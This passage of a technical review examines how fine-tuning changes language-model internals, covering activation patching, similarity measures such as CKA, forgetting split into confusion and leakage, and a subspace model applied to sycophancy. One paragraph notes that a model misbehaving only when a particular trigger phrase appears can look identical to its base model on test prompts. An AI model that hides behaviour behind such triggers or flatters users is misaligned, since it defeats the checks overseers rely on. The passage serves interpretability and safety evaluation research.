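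The base model answered 36.3% of 1,074 questions correctly, and ordinary LoRA training raised this to 71.9%. Training also made the activations fit ideal circles more closely. R² rose by 0.23 on average for the periods the model was thought to use, and by about 0.04 for others. A second LoRA, trained only to move the activations at layer 18 towards ideal circles, with no penalty for wrong answers, reached 73.3% accuracy.

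Both results suggest that sharper circles produce better answers, but patching did not support this. Copying the fine-tuned values into the base model within the supervised planes, which span 14 dimensions, raised accuracy only to 37.3%, recovering about 3% of the improvement from fine-tuning. Patching a random subspace of the same size did no better. Patching the 16 directions with the largest activation differences between the two models recovered most of the improvement.

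The number of directions can't explain that contrast, since 14 and 16 are almost the same. Evidently the base model's later layers can use the fine-tuned activations, and the part they use lies largely outside the planes. The circles may still matter in combination with those other directions. Replacing the fine-tuned model's values within the planes with the base model's would help to test this, because accuracy should fall if the improvement depends on the circles.

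A second task gave a similar result. The model had to learn where to break lines in text wrapped to a fixed width, and it uses a helix to represent the number of characters so far. Ordinary training cut the average error from 13.5 characters to 4.6, and training on the helix alone cut it to 7.3. Patching the helix from either trained model into the base model lowered the error only to 12.9, which is 7% of the improvement from ordinary training and 10% of the improvement from training on the helix alone.

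A probe for the expected structure would have detected a real change in both tasks, and someone could easily have mistaken that change for the cause. The directions that accounted for most of the improvement on the months task came from comparing the activations directly, without a theory of what they meant.

### High similarity and lost behaviour

A model can also stop giving its old answers while it continues to distinguish between them. Ruscio, Nabarro and Thompson (2026), in *A Step Towards Forgetting*, split the loss on an old task into two parts. If *S* is the set of old answers and *y* the correct one,

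−log p(*y*) = −log p(*y* given an answer in *S*) − log p(any answer in *S*)

The first part, confusion, grows when the model mixes up the old answers. The second, leakage, grows when probability moves to words outside the set.

Researchers taught three small language models to classify the sentiment of film reviews, and then the topic of news stories. In all 18 runs, leakage on the sentiment task increased, meaning that the models became less likely to answer "positive" or "negative". In 16 of those runs, confusion decreased, meaning that the models became better at choosing between the two answers. In three Pythia runs, accuracy on the sentiment task fell to zero over the full vocabulary, but it was 63%, 78% and 81% when the researchers considered only the two sentiment answers.

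Shifting the last layer's activations by the same amount for every input could cause pure leakage. Suppose the scores before conversion to probabilities are 2 for the correct answer, 0 for the wrong one and −2 for an unrelated word. The correct answer then has a probability of 87%. If the shift raises the unrelated word's score by 6, that probability falls to 12%, but the ratio between the probabilities of the correct and wrong answers stays the same. CKA, RSA and Procrustes distance would show no change in the last layer, if we ignore any normalisation before the output. This example only illustrates what the measures can miss, because Ruscio and colleagues' split describes output probabilities and doesn't identify the change in activations behind them.

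High similarity to the base model is therefore poor evidence that a fine-tuned model is safe. Chen and colleagues' GRPO runs learned their task, yet most of them stayed inside the rerun band for CKA on general text. Measured similarity also depends on the choice of prompts. If a model misbehaves only when a particular phrase appears, and no test prompt contains it, the activations on those prompts can match the base model's perfectly.

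### Moved geometry, moved inputs or a changed effect

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, propose a model that separates three ways in which fine-tuning can change a behaviour. They select units whose activity predicts the behaviour and find a few directions, *U*, that summarise how those units vary. An input's coordinates along these directions are *z*, and the probability of the behaviour is approximately

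p = σ(β·(*z* + τ))

where σ turns any number into a probability, β sets how strongly each coordinate affects the behaviour, and τ sets the threshold.

Fine-tuning can change the directions, the inputs' coordinates, or β and τ. With one direction, β = 2, τ = 0 and an input at *z* = 1, the probability is 88%. If the direction stays the same, moving the input to *z* = −1 lowers the probability to 12%, while keeping the input at *z* = 1 and reducing β to 0.2 lowers it to 55%.

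Wang and colleagues use the average squared cosine of the angles between the old and new subspaces to measure whether the directions moved. A single direction that turns by 30°, as in Tsatsos's distilled models, would score 0.75. Wang and colleagues measure the effect on behaviour separately, with interventions.

They applied this approach to repetitive text and to sycophancy, or agreeing with whatever the user believes, across 23 models from four families. They also tracked controlled training runs and concluded that SFT tends to move the directions, while reward-based training mostly keeps them and changes how the model uses them. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that SFT stands out from its reruns and GRPO does not. However, a light training run of either kind will move the directions less than a heavy one, so a fair comparison needs runs that change the behaviour by similar amounts.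 The method can also miss a new mechanism outside the selected units, because it would not appear in *U*.

The three cases need different tests. A frozen probe can detect moved directions, and its average score can show that the inputs have moved. A change in β may lie entirely in later weights, in which case comparing this layer's activations can't detect it. One way to test for it is to shift both models' activations the same distance along a direction and compare the outputs.

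Laubrock pushed the models' representations of the negated statements two standard deviations along the direction from false to true. This moved the SFT models' log-odds towards the right answer by 0.36 in Apertus and 1.07 in OLMo 2. In the base models, the effect was no larger than that of control directions. SFT therefore seems to have connected an existing distinction between true and false to the models' answers, although Laubrock treats the result as a consistency check, not as independent proof.

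### What patching can't settle

A successful patch shows where a difference is present, which may not be where it arose. By layer 16, the tokens after the text already contain information from it, gathered in the layers below, and patching them transfers all of that information. An effect also does not prove that a mechanism is new, since Chen and colleagues' SFT-only features affected the base model too.

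Patching can also create states that neither model would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple proof in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. If all of a network's natural activations lie within a circle of radius 1 around zero, taking unit 1 from (1, 0) and unit 2 from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the circle. Some patches will leave the natural region unless that region is a box aligned with the units. They also tested three common methods of altering activations in real networks, and all three moved the activations away from their natural distribution.

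An unnatural state created by a patch may be harmless. If the next step multiplies the activation *h* by a matrix *W*, an unnatural addition *v* with *Wv* = 0 does not change the result, because *W*(*h* + *v*) = *Wh*. In other cases, the state may activate a pathway that ordinary inputs never use. If that pathway happens to produce the predicted answer, the patch appears to confirm an explanation that is wrong for the unpatched network. The state may also change behaviour that the test doesn't measure.

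Patching between two checkpoints carries this risk even when it copies whole activations, because a state that is natural for the donor may be unnatural for the recipient. In Laubrock's table, the Apertus base model scores 0.43 on authorship, the fine-tuned model scores −0.04, and the patched base model scores −0.42. The patch moved the base model's score by 181% of the difference between the two models, past the fine-tuned model's score.

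Laubrock checked for the same problem when joining the lower layers of one checkpoint to the upper layers of the other. On factual statements that SFT had hardly affected, the combined models stayed within 0.08 of the two original checkpoints' range. On authorship, some fell outside the range by up to 0.46. So joining checkpoints doesn't disrupt every judgement, but the factual task was also much easier for the models, and answers near chance are easier to reorder. A fairer control would be another task where performance is near chance and SFT had changed nothing.

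Grant and colleagues suggest reducing the problem by training the intervention with a penalty for moving activations away from natural ones. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, the penalty brought the patched states closer to natural ones without lowering the intervention's accuracy. They present it as a first step, since whether an unnatural state is misleading depends on the claim being made about the network.
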